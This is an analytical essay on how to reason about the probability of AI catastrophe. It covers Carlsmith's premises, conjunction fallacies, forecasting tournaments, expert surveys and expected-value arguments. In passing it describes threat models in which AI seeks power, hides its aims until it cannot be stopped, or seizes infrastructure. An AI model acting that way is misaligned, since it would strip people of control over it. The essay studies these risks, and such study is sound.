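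Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) recounts that before the first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945, somebody asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. The burden of proof lay with those who wanted to go ahead, not with the person who raised the worry. This seems right when needless caution would only delay a test and a mistaken decision to go ahead would end the world.

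They could meet that burden because, according to the same talk, the laws governing nuclear reactions were fairly simple and well understood. No theory of comparable quality describes how an AI more capable than people would behave. At present, companies couldn't prove that such a system was safe before they built it, and critics couldn't prove that it was dangerous. Companies would therefore have to stop if the burden of proof were theirs, and would carry on if it were the critics', so a dispute about who has the burden amounts to a dispute about whether to build the system.

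The quarrel is still worth having, because people have to decide what to do, and it matters which error is worse, who would suffer from it, and who can most easily find out more. AI companies have the models and the staff to test them, so putting the burden of proof on the companies would give them a reason to do research that outsiders can't do. But these considerations are about how to act, not how likely the danger is. The researcher's brother makes a mistake if he concludes that the danger has almost no chance of being real because nobody has proven it, and the researcher would make the same mistake if she concluded that AI probably isn't safe because nobody has proven that it is.

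### The same norms and different answers

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that people who avoid all these mistakes must, in a sense, end up agreeing. If two people start from the same prior, update by conditionalization, and each know the other's current credence (and know that the other knows it, and so on), their credences are equal, even if they have seen different evidence. So when two Bayesians have told each other their credences and still disagree, either one of them isn't following the rules, or they don't trust each other to follow them, or they started from different priors.

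The Forecasting Research Institute tested this hope on AI in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about ten times the superforecasters'. The 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then worked in mixed teams. The Institute offered money for persuading others as well as for forecasting well, but most of the gap remained after four months.

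One of the tournament's shorter-term questions was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. It happened in July 2025, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 in the experts' favour. A person who had trusted the two groups equally about the pace of AI should now give the experts about 79% of the weight and the superforecasters 21%. How much more weight she should give the experts on extinction depends on how closely she thinks the two questions are connected.

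The Institute organized the collaboration between 22 concerned and sceptical forecasters to find out why the gap had not closed. The participants had time to read each other's arguments and question each other, and misunderstanding did not seem to be the main cause. Their expectations about the next few years did not seem to be the main cause either, since the questions due to be settled by 2030 accounted for little of the disagreement. The two groups were also surprisingly close about the very long run. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic saw a 30% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or drastically reduce its numbers or its well-being, and the median in the concerned group was 40%. They differed mainly about this century, where their figures were 0.12% and 20%.

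Much of that difference came from their starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes the extinction of a large and widespread species within 80 years very unlikely. The concerned group tended to reason that when a more capable species arrives, as humans did, less capable ones often die out. The two groups were using different reference classes, both of which contain real cases. Moving someone from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200. Hardly any single event before 2030 could provide that, which helps to explain why the best questions the group found were expected to close so little of the gap.

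Pinker and Alexander had a less orderly version of the same argument in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September, Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's posts about people who fear AI, challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called such debates a spectator sport and asked whether it wouldn't be better to bet on verifiable predictions than on which speaker an audience prefers. "We're both rationalists," he wrote, adding that they agreed on almost everything. But he stood by his view that most scenarios in which AI destroys humanity are preposterous, starting with the one in which a machine told to make paperclips uses people's bodies as raw material.

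Alexander replied on 6 October that he had proposed the debate to make Pinker defend his public writing on AI sentence by sentence, not to find the truth. He thought that writing had been dishonourable. He still answered Pinker's arguments, starting with the one about whether intelligence is a single quantity. Psychologists have found that in rats and primates, as in people, individuals who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, so he saw no reason to think general intelligence was peculiar to humans.

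In his second answer, on 23 November, Pinker noted that Alexander had put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and remarked that this made it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The comparison is effective because it sets a number that people find hard to picture beside one that traders bet on every day. But the two numbers differ in how they can be checked. Traders adjust Rubio's odds as news arrives, and everyone will know in 2028 whether the traders were right.

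According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker called Alexander's estimates "moods with decimal points". Pinker, who has spent part of his career explaining Bayes' theorem, was objecting that the estimates rest on one dubious assumption after another, though the phrase sounds like a rejection of probabilities for one-off events. His complaint goes back at least to a passage that Marginal Revolution quoted in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). Someone who accepts every norm of belief can make the same complaint, because it is about what Alexander put into the calculation.

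Robbins's piece is a satire in which the novelist Ayn Rand awards points to Pinker and Alexander, but it includes a useful list of what they agree on. Both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. They disagree, among other things, about whether AI's dependence on people would protect us. Pinker thinks it would, because people make the chips and generate the electricity that any AI needs, but Alexander expects people to hand over control of both.

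That question would suit the kind of bet that Pinker said he preferred. If people give AI systems control of power stations and chip factories, they will do it gradually and in public, so the two men could agree now on what would count as control and check each year how far it had gone. Either man could then lose part of the argument before any catastrophe, though the bet would not settle whether AI will kill everyone.

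## Arguments with many steps

Pinker's complaint that Alexander's estimates rest on one dubious assumption after another relies partly on the conjunction rule, under which each further thing a conclusion requires can lower its probability but never raise it. The opposite holds for each further possibility that would be enough on its own. Arguments about AI combine claims in both ways, and people tend to misjudge the probability in both cases.

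### Every step or any route

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) broke one version of the argument for AI risk into six premises about the years up to 2070. He gave each premise a conditional probability, his estimate of how likely it was if all the earlier premises were true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
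| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some AI in use seeks power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
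| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought four of the six premises more likely than not and gave the other two 40% each. But by his estimates, the chance that all six are true is only about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. A reader who now treated the first two premises as certain and kept his other figures would get about 10%.

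The 5% is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Carlsmith's estimate as an example of a conjunctive model, in which disaster requires several conditions together. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe by five independent routes, such as an engineered virus or a war between automated armies, and each has a 5% chance. The chance of escaping all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 23%. Adding the five chances would give 25%, which is slightly too high because it counts some futures more than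 once.

The answer depends heavily on the routes being independent. If all five require that people can't switch off a rogue AI, they will tend to be possible or impossible together. In the extreme case, where either all of them happen or none does, the total probability is still 5%. A long list of ways that AI could kill everyone is therefore less alarming if they all depend on the same unlikely failure.

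### How people judge combinations

The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel tested such judgments with bets in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973). In one bet, a person won by drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. In another, 90% of the marbles were red, but the person had to draw red seven times in a row, putting the marble back each time. In a third, only 10% were red, but one red marble in seven draws was enough to win.

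The simple bet has a 50% chance of winning, seven reds in a row has a 48% chance, and at least one red in seven has a 52% chance. Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the simple bet, and the simple bet to at least one red in seven, so they chose the worse bet both times. Each choice lowered their chance of winning by only two percentage points. They seem to have started from the chance of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and not moved far enough from it. Their choices show that people overrate the chance that everything on a list will happen and underrate the chance that at least one thing on it will, but not by how much.

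Some people even rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone, though it can't be. Carlson and Yates found in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* that this error was very common and didn't come from reading "A or B" as "A or B, but not both". They suggest that people do something like averaging. Suppose A has an 80% chance and B a 20% chance. Averaging would give 50% for both "A and B" and "A or B". Both estimates would be wrong, because "A and B" can't be more probable than 20% and "A or B" can't be less probable than 80%.

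Averaging can't explain every case, though. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a student training to run the mile and asked people to rank several possible results. Almost half ranked "he runs a fast second half and finishes in under four minutes" above both "he runs a fast second half" and "he finishes in under four minutes". An average of two numbers can't be higher than both. People were probably judging how well the fast second half would explain the fast mile.

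In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave people more experience of how often single events happened. Their estimates for combinations of events then tracked the true figures more closely but were still too high. Reminding people of the single probabilities while they made their estimates did reduce the error, so part of the difficulty may be keeping several numbers in mind. According to Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, 80% or more of answers break the conjunction rule for some pairs of events, and hardly any do for others. We therefore can't assume that people make this mistake to the same extent when the subject is AI.

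### Detailed forecasts

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, although both could not happen without the suspension.

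Students made the same mistake when they gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned over 1,000 people than to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned over 1,000 people.

People seem to find an outcome easier to believe when they are given a cause for it. In another problem, 58% of students thought it more likely that a randomly chosen man was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the age and the heart attack belonged to different men, so that neither fact helped to explain the other. Tversky and Kahneman warned that a lawyer who fills gaps in the evidence with guesses about motive can make a case more convincing but less likely to be true.

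The Istanbul result doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. No forecaster saw both versions, so nobody knowingly ranked the longer story above the shorter one. The detailed scenario may have inflated the second group's estimate. Or the first group's estimate may have been too low because they overlooked the possibility of an invasion, an oversight the scenario corrected. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way to judge its probability.

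Forecasts of AI written as stories have both effects. *AI 2027* describes the arrival of superhuman AI in detail, and explains that it does so because claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, told the podcast AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors hadn't found good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. A reader who can't imagine how software could kill anyone learns more from such a story than from a probability of 10% alone, and can say exactly where he stops believing the story.

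But he may come away thinking the story more probable than its authors do. A forecast might contain twenty developments, each 90% likely if the earlier ones have happened. Every step will seem natural to someone reading in order, but the chance that all twenty happen is only 12%. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, told the Lawfare podcast that the scenario was the single future they thought most likely, and that the real one would probably differ from it in many ways.

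The date in the title of *AI 2027* caused a similar confusion. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain there that the scenario depicts artificial general intelligence arriving in roughly the year its authors thought most likely, while their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. Someone could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other single year, and still be 85% sure that it would not arrive that year. The authors first said this in a footnote and later moved it to the foreword.

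It is also a mistake to reject a story's ending because the whole story is improbable. Even if a scenario has only a 1% chance of coming true in every detail, AI might still take over in some other way, in a different year or through a different company. The probability of takeover is the combined probability of all the ways it could happen. Pinker's criticism of the paperclip scenario is a good reason to doubt that scenario, but it lowers the probability of takeover only by as much as that scenario contributed.

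People may therefore overrate the story they have just read and underrate those nobody has written, including stories in which an AI is defeated. An AI that plans to take over needs a series of things to go right, while people could stop it by detecting the plan, cutting off the power, or exploiting a mistake that no one foresaw. Tversky and Kahneman noted that, for this reason, scenarios favour the success of a careful plan over its failure.

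### The dispute over multiplying

In the 2023 statement that Marginal Revolution quoted, Pinker said that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and add more until their scenarios are neither plausible nor grounded in experience. He thought such reasoning "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals" and leaves out the countless nuisances of the physical and human world.

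Objecting that an argument has many uncertain steps could mean that its conclusion is improbable, or that nobody can say how probable it is. Carlsmith's figures support the second claim better than the first. When he tried low and high values for his premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Small doubts about each step produced a large doubt about the result. But the probability could be higher as well as lower than his estimate, so that doubt isn't a reason to settle on a very low number.

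Carlsmith shared some of Pinker's unease. He wrote that the whole picture felt like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions usually turn out to be wrong. He tried to adjust his probabilities for this, and for the fact that most of the people he discussed AI with were already worried about it.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky makes the opposite complaint, that splitting a claim into stages can make almost anything look improbable. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of whether Donald Trump would win the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at about 75%.

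Yudkowsky's main point is about conditional probability. The chance of two things happening together is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is the chance of B once A has happened, which may be very different from the chance of B as things look now. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a forecaster in August 2015 saw a 20% chance that Trump had a strong hold on Republican voters. If he did, he would pass each stage with a probability of 90%, and if not, 40%. Before the first stage, his chance of passing any given stage is therefore (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.5. But passing the first stage makes a strong hold more likely, so his chance at the second is then above 50%.

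| | Using 50% for every stage | Using conditional probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Passing all six stages, as seen in August 2015 | 1.6% | 11% |
| Passing the last two, after passing the first four | 25% | 72% |

Both columns start from the same beliefs about Trump. The first gives too low a probability because it leaves the forecaster's beliefs unchanged after each success. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know the rule get this wrong, because they change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when one happens.

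He describes two further errors. First, people overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party's convention, but as the wiki page *Multiple Stage Fallacy* points out, Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that there was no fight. Second, people avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. If each of ten stages really has a 95% chance, the whole sequence has a 60% chance, but someone who thinks 95% sounds overconfident and says 80% for each stage gets 11%. A person who wants a low answer can also get one by adding stages.

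Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason this way. One example he called ridiculous was Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the practice of freezing people who have died in the hope that someone will be able to revive them. Kaufman disagreed, replying that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was by far the most likely. He wanted to see more cases of people trying the method before anyone called it a fallacy.

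A reader defended part of Yudkowsky's criticism. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, it would probably be for a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. Scientists would then also be more likely to work out how to revive people. Adjusting each of Kaufman's roughly thirty probabilities for all the earlier successes would be very hard.

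Carlsmith discusses these biases in his own report and thinks they don't rule the method out. An estimate with few or no steps can hide conditions that still have to be met, and some outcomes do need many things to go a certain way. He tried condensing his argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

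Listing many routes to catastrophe can make the risk look too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance, the total is about 10%, but someone who feels that no serious danger should get less than 5% will arrive at about 40%. The same reluctance to use extreme numbers makes an argument with a long chain of steps look too weak.

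The two sides agree about how to multiply probabilities but disagree about whether catastrophe needs many things to go wrong or safety needs many things to go right. Lifland complained in *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* that Carlsmith considers how people might avoid a catastrophe, when he should consider how they could reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith's framing could bias readers towards low estimates. Suppose there are five conditions, each 80% likely if the earlier ones hold. If catastrophe needs all five, its probability is 33%, but if safety needs all five, the probability of catastrophe is 67%.

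The right description depends on whether people can recover from a failure. Carlsmith thought it plausible that AI systems would steal money or seize infrastructure, that people would contain them, and that companies and governments would then become more careful. On that view, many things must go wrong before a catastrophe. He also thought this correction might fail if AI improved very quickly or hid its aims until it was too late to stop it. If a single failure could be final, every precaution has to work. This is a disagreement about AI, and people who accept all the probabilistic norms can take either side.

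Estimating by stages is still useful, as long as people treat the product as rough. Sceptics can say which step they doubt, and readers can see how the estimate should change as events happen. For example, *AI 2027*'s own follow-up, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, found that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario had predicted. A reader who doubted the early steps in 2025 should now think the later ones more likely too, at least those that depend on the speed of progress. This finding has less bearing on whether a superintelligent AI would want to harm anyone.

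### Distrusting an argument one cannot refute

Suppose the researcher takes her brother through all six of Carlsmith's premises. He can't find anything wrong with them, but he still doesn't believe the conclusion. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay Alexander wrote in 2013 and reposted in 2019, explains why such a refusal often makes sense, though she may think it irrational. Alexander is himself very worried about AI.

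When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around a series of cosmic disasters. Velikovsky's argument seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. He stopped going back and forth after reading other unorthodox historians. They were nearly as persuasive, but their theories contradicted one another, so most had to be wrong. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believed.

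He defends this with Bayes' theorem. If false claims come with arguments as convincing as those for true claims, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a listener should keep his prior. Finding an argument convincing is good evidence only for someone who can usually see through bad ones. Suppose an expert and a newcomer both find the arguments for 90% of the true claims in some field convincing. If the expert is also convinced by the arguments for only 5% of the false claims, her likelihood ratio is 18. If the newcomer is convinced by 80% of them, his is about 1.1. So when the same argument convinces both equally, the expert should update much more than the newcomer.

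A newcomer is more likely to miss an error in a long argument, because each step could contain one. He can suspect that a step is wrong without knowing which one. He should be equally suspicious of a clever argument that AI is safe.

Research on how people evaluate what others tell them suggests that this caution is normal. In 2010 the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and six colleagues proposed that people have a set of mental abilities for avoiding misinformation, which they called epistemic vigilance. People depend on others for most of what they know, but speakers can be mistaken or dishonest. Listeners therefore assess whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and whether the content fits what they already believe. Sperber and colleagues thought that argument helps when listeners don't trust a speaker enough to take her word for something, because she can show them that it follows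 from things they already accept.

People do change their minds in response to arguments they can check. Most students working alone fail a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, but small groups do much better after discussing it. Once somebody explains the right answer, anyone can see that it works. An argument about superintelligent AI can't be checked this way, so listeners have to rely more on the source and on their existing beliefs.

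A source's credibility and a claim's fit with existing beliefs are both poor guides to whether a claim about AI risk is true. Hubinger knows a great deal about AI, but this doesn't make him good at forecasting extinction, and people disagreed about whether AI companies' warnings were admissions of danger or marketing. A clash with existing beliefs doesn't show much either, since most people formed their beliefs about machines before machines could hold a conversation, and a true claim about a new technology may sound as strange as a false one.

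Alexander's own solution, to defer to the experts, is also harder to apply to AI. Nearly all archaeologists reject Velikovsky, but AI researchers are divided. In Grace's survey, 38% to 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster. Someone who defers to the whole profession ends up uncertain. If he remains confident that there will be no such disaster, he must be relying on his own judgment or on the experts he finds most reassuring.

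This caution can also take too long. Alexander praises doctors who ignore exciting new studies until other researchers have repeated them, because so many medical studies are wrong. This works when the evidence keeps accumulating and a delay does less harm than a mistake. But nobody can repeat the development of superintelligence to see how it usually turns out. Alexander also accepts the more general drawback that if everyone refused to follow strange arguments, nobody would find out when a basic and widely held belief was wrong.

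His essay overstates the case when he says he refuses to admit "even the slightest possibility" that an unorthodox theory of the Bronze Age is right. His Bayesian argument justifies only keeping his prior, and a prior is rarely zero. If the brother thought there was a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe before his sister began, and he can't judge her argument, he should still think there is a 1% chance when she finishes.

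## Acting on a risk that will probably not happen

If the brother keeps his credence of 1%, he thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. He may still have a reason to do something about it. Under choice by expected value, a precaution that costs C and removes a probability p of losing L is worth taking when

pL > C

The rule does not require p to be above one half, or anywhere near it.

### From house insurance to extinction

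Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in any year. The expected loss is $300 a year. An insurer has to charge more than that, say $450, to cover its own costs, so an owner who cared only about her average wealth would turn the policy down. But most people would suffer more from losing their last $50,000 than from losing the same amount out of a fortune. Suppose the owner has $350,000, including the house, and every halving of her wealth would be equally bad for her. Her utility is then the logarithm of her wealth. A fire would leave her with a seventh of what she had, which would lower her utility by ln 7, or about 1.95. A 0.1% chance of that lowers her expected utility by about 0.00195, as much as paying $680 would, so the policy is worth buying at $450.

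She will probably get nothing for her money, because the chance that she never has a fire in forty years is 96%. The researcher's brother very likely insures his own home, so he already pays to guard against something he believes won't happen.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. For these, p in the rule is the size of the reduction. Gowers gets his figure of eight million expected lives by multiplying a 0.1% cut in the risk of extinction by L, the world's population. If mathematicians achieved that cut for a billion dollars, each expected life saved would cost about $125, far less than rich countries spend to prevent a death on the roads.

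The arithmetic is the same as for the house, but many people who accept the first calculation balk at the second. One reason is that nobody would ever observe the expected saving of eight million lives. An insurer covering 10,000 such houses expects about ten fires a year, so the expected loss shows up in its accounts. But there is only one human species, and the work Gowers describes would save either everyone or no one, with a 999 in 1,000 chance of making no difference. This can't be the whole explanation, because the owner also has only one house, and many people still accept the calculation in that case.

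A better reason for hesitating is that the chance of a fire comes from records, whereas the 0.1% is a supposition about how much some mathematicians could change a risk that nobody has measured. Gowers introduced the figure with an "if", so a reader can accept the conclusion he draws from it while doubting that the work would achieve anything like that much.

Acting on the second calculation also takes more. The owner only has to buy one policy, but if a billion dollars is a bargain at $125 a life, the next billion probably is too, and the rule sets no point at which a person has done her share. Someone might resist the calculation because of how much she would have to do if she accepted it, as Gowers did when he avoided reading about the subject.

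### How people treat small chances of large losses

People often don't follow the rule of weighing a loss by its probability when the probability is small. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, with the chance of the loss ranging from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except when the chance was 1%. At 1%, the expected loss was four cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid much more. In a second experiment, they kept the chance at 1% and raised the loss to $40. The bids split in the same way and stayed split over 50 rounds, so experience did not bring people closer to the rule.

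Theil's *To Insure or not to Insure?* describes laboratory studies from 1977 in which people preferred to insure against likely small losses rather than rare large ones, although insurance is mostly for rare large losses. Later studies found a weaker effect.

People also have trouble telling one small probability from another. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, cites a study in which people would pay about the same premium whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of these figures, which is hard to judge on its own. But people have trouble even when they can compare figures. In another study, they would pay only 20% more to cut their risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000.

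Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for focusing on how bad an outcome is and giving too little weight to how likely it is. He thinks it is worst when the outcome arouses strong feelings. His main evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people to imagine a study that might cost them $20 or give them a painful but harmless electric shock. The table shows the median amount they would pay to avoid taking part.

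| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The amounts for the money are roughly what the rule requires, but the payment to avoid the shock rose by less than half when the risk was 99 times as large.

Sunstein ran a similar study with 83 law students in Chicago, asking what they would pay to remove a risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description of the risk, and others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. When the risk rose tenfold, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, the average payment rose from $71 to $194 with the plain description and from $133 to $241 with the gruesome one. Both payments rose by much less than the risk did. The smaller proportional increase with the gruesome description fits his theory, but with so few students it could be chance.

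These results may help explain why a 10% chance of extinction left one listener relieved and horrified many others. Sunstein suggests that people tend to sort situations into safe and unsafe, and a listener who does this will react in much the same way to 1% and 10%. But the bids in the insurance experiment were badly off only at 1%, so a general difficulty with small probabilities does not obviously explain why someone who sincerely gives extinction a 10% chance would do nothing.

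Dismissing a small risk is often sensible, because nobody has time to consider every 1 in 500,000 chance of death. Sunstein accepts that a person may do best to treat such a risk as zero. But if 200 million people each face that risk, a regulator responsible for them can't treat it as zero, because she should expect 400 of them to die. Extinction is unusual because the small chance each person faces is also the chance that everyone dies, so a risk that looks negligible to one person can be very large for a government.

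### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Taken to extremes, the rule leads to conclusions that hardly anyone accepts. Yudkowsky named the best-known example Pascal's mugging in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later published a version of it. An unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow and use magic to give him a trillion extra years of happy life. The man gives this a one in a trillion chance, so the offer is worth one expected year. If he values the wallet more than that, the stranger can promise a thousand trillion years instead. Unless the probability he assigns falls as fast as the promise grows, the rule will require him to hand over the wallet once the promise is large enough.

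Philosophers call a theory of choice fanatical if, for any good outcome a person could have for certain, it ranks a chance of some much better outcome higher, however tiny the chance. Expected value is fanatical if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. One way to avoid this is to set a limit, but then saving a million more lives adds almost no value when the outcome is already close to the limit. The man could also say that bigger promises are less believable in proportion to their size. That seems right for strangers in the street, who can easily name a bigger number, but the probability axioms don't require it.

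A third response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, but many small risks can add up to a large one. Sunstein mentions a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, that adds up to about 1%, yet a person who ignores the risk on each trip because it is below her threshold will never wear a seat belt.

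People who worry about AI usually reply that they don't need to settle these questions because their probabilities aren't tiny. Besides the figures from Hinton and Hubinger, Axios reports that Elon Musk has put the risk of extinction as high as 20%. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 comes to about 30 million expected deaths among eight billion people. Someone can think these estimates are baseless, but refusing to act on a sincere credence of 10% differs from refusing to give the stranger the wallet.

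The reply addresses the total risk, not the part that a precaution would remove. If 1,000 mathematicians shared Gowers's 0.1% reduction equally, each would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million. That is small enough for many people to ignore. But if all 1,000 mathematicians ignored it, they would lose the whole 0.1% reduction, just as the small risks that the driver ignores add up to a 1% chance of death. The comparison with the mugging is fairer when someone defends a tiny reduction in risk by counting trillions of people who might live in the future. Gowers's calculation counts only people alive now.

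### Precautions that cause harm

A precaution can also do harm. Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out that people who are afraid of flying may drive instead, which increases their risk. The C in the rule therefore has to include both the precaution's price and the harm it does.

Suppose, to use made-up figures, that pausing AI development for a year would delay medicines that would have saved five million lives in that time. Five million is about 0.06% of the world's eight billion people, so the pause would be worth it only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% and that researchers would use the year well may find that easy to believe, but someone who thinks researchers would learn nothing useful until they had more advanced systems will not.

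A pause could even raise the risk, for instance if careful companies stopped and careless ones overtook them. When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether he was concerned about extinction, he said he wasn't, but that if America didn't win at AI "we're going to be put in a very bad position" (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). He was talking about national advantage, but people who fear extinction can also worry about losing the lead if they trust another country's developers less than their own.

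If a pause raised the probability of extinction, the size of the loss would count against the pause, because the rule would multiply that increase by the same eight billion lives. So to justify a precaution, people have to show that it would make the catastrophe less likely, not just that a lot is at stake.

### The plane that might crash

Comparing AI to a dangerous plane is a popular way to make people take a 10% risk seriously. The comparison comes from a March 2023 *New York Times* essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, in which Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it said it had a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. When Raskin repeated this on television, the interviewer replied "Leave me at the gate!", according to *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*.

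The engineers stand for AI researchers who answered a survey in the summer of 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the survey as a rerun of a 2016 survey by the same group, which Katja Grace leads. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading conferences, and 738 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey. AI Impacts asked them about extremely bad outcomes in three ways.

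| What the question asked for | Median answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI will be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% |
| The chance that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 5% |
| The chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes such an outcome | 10% |

On the first of these questions, 48% of respondents gave at least 10%, and another 25% gave zero (Grace, 2022). Only 149 people answered the question about AI advances in general, and 162 answered the one about control. Failing to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, yet it got the higher median, which AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* calls weird. Different people answered the two questions, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with forecasters in Istanbul, so nobody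 knowingly broke the conjunction rule.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell checked the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction. She objected that it rested on the 162 people who answered the question about control, about half of whom (roughly 81 people) gave 10% or more. Sundin also rejected the claim in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*.

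AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that few people answered each question because the survey randomly showed people different versions, and that hardly anyone skipped a question they saw. This answers the complaint about small numbers well. A random sample of 162 is enough to estimate a share of one half to within about eight percentage points. The 83% who never replied are a more serious worry, since people who fear AI might have been keener to take part.

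Later surveys give some reassurance about this. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) got answers from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those they contacted. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. The median was 5%, both for the whole group and for those who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI, so a few worried enthusiasts can't have produced that figure. In the latest survey, from 2024, more than half gave at least 10%. "Half the engineers" is therefore a fair description of those who reply.

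It is less clear what the researchers mean by 10%. In the plane analogy everyone dies, but the survey questions also cover a permanent loss of human power, and AI Impacts concedes that some researchers may have had little fear of literal extinction. The critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object to how the questions were framed and think that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing.

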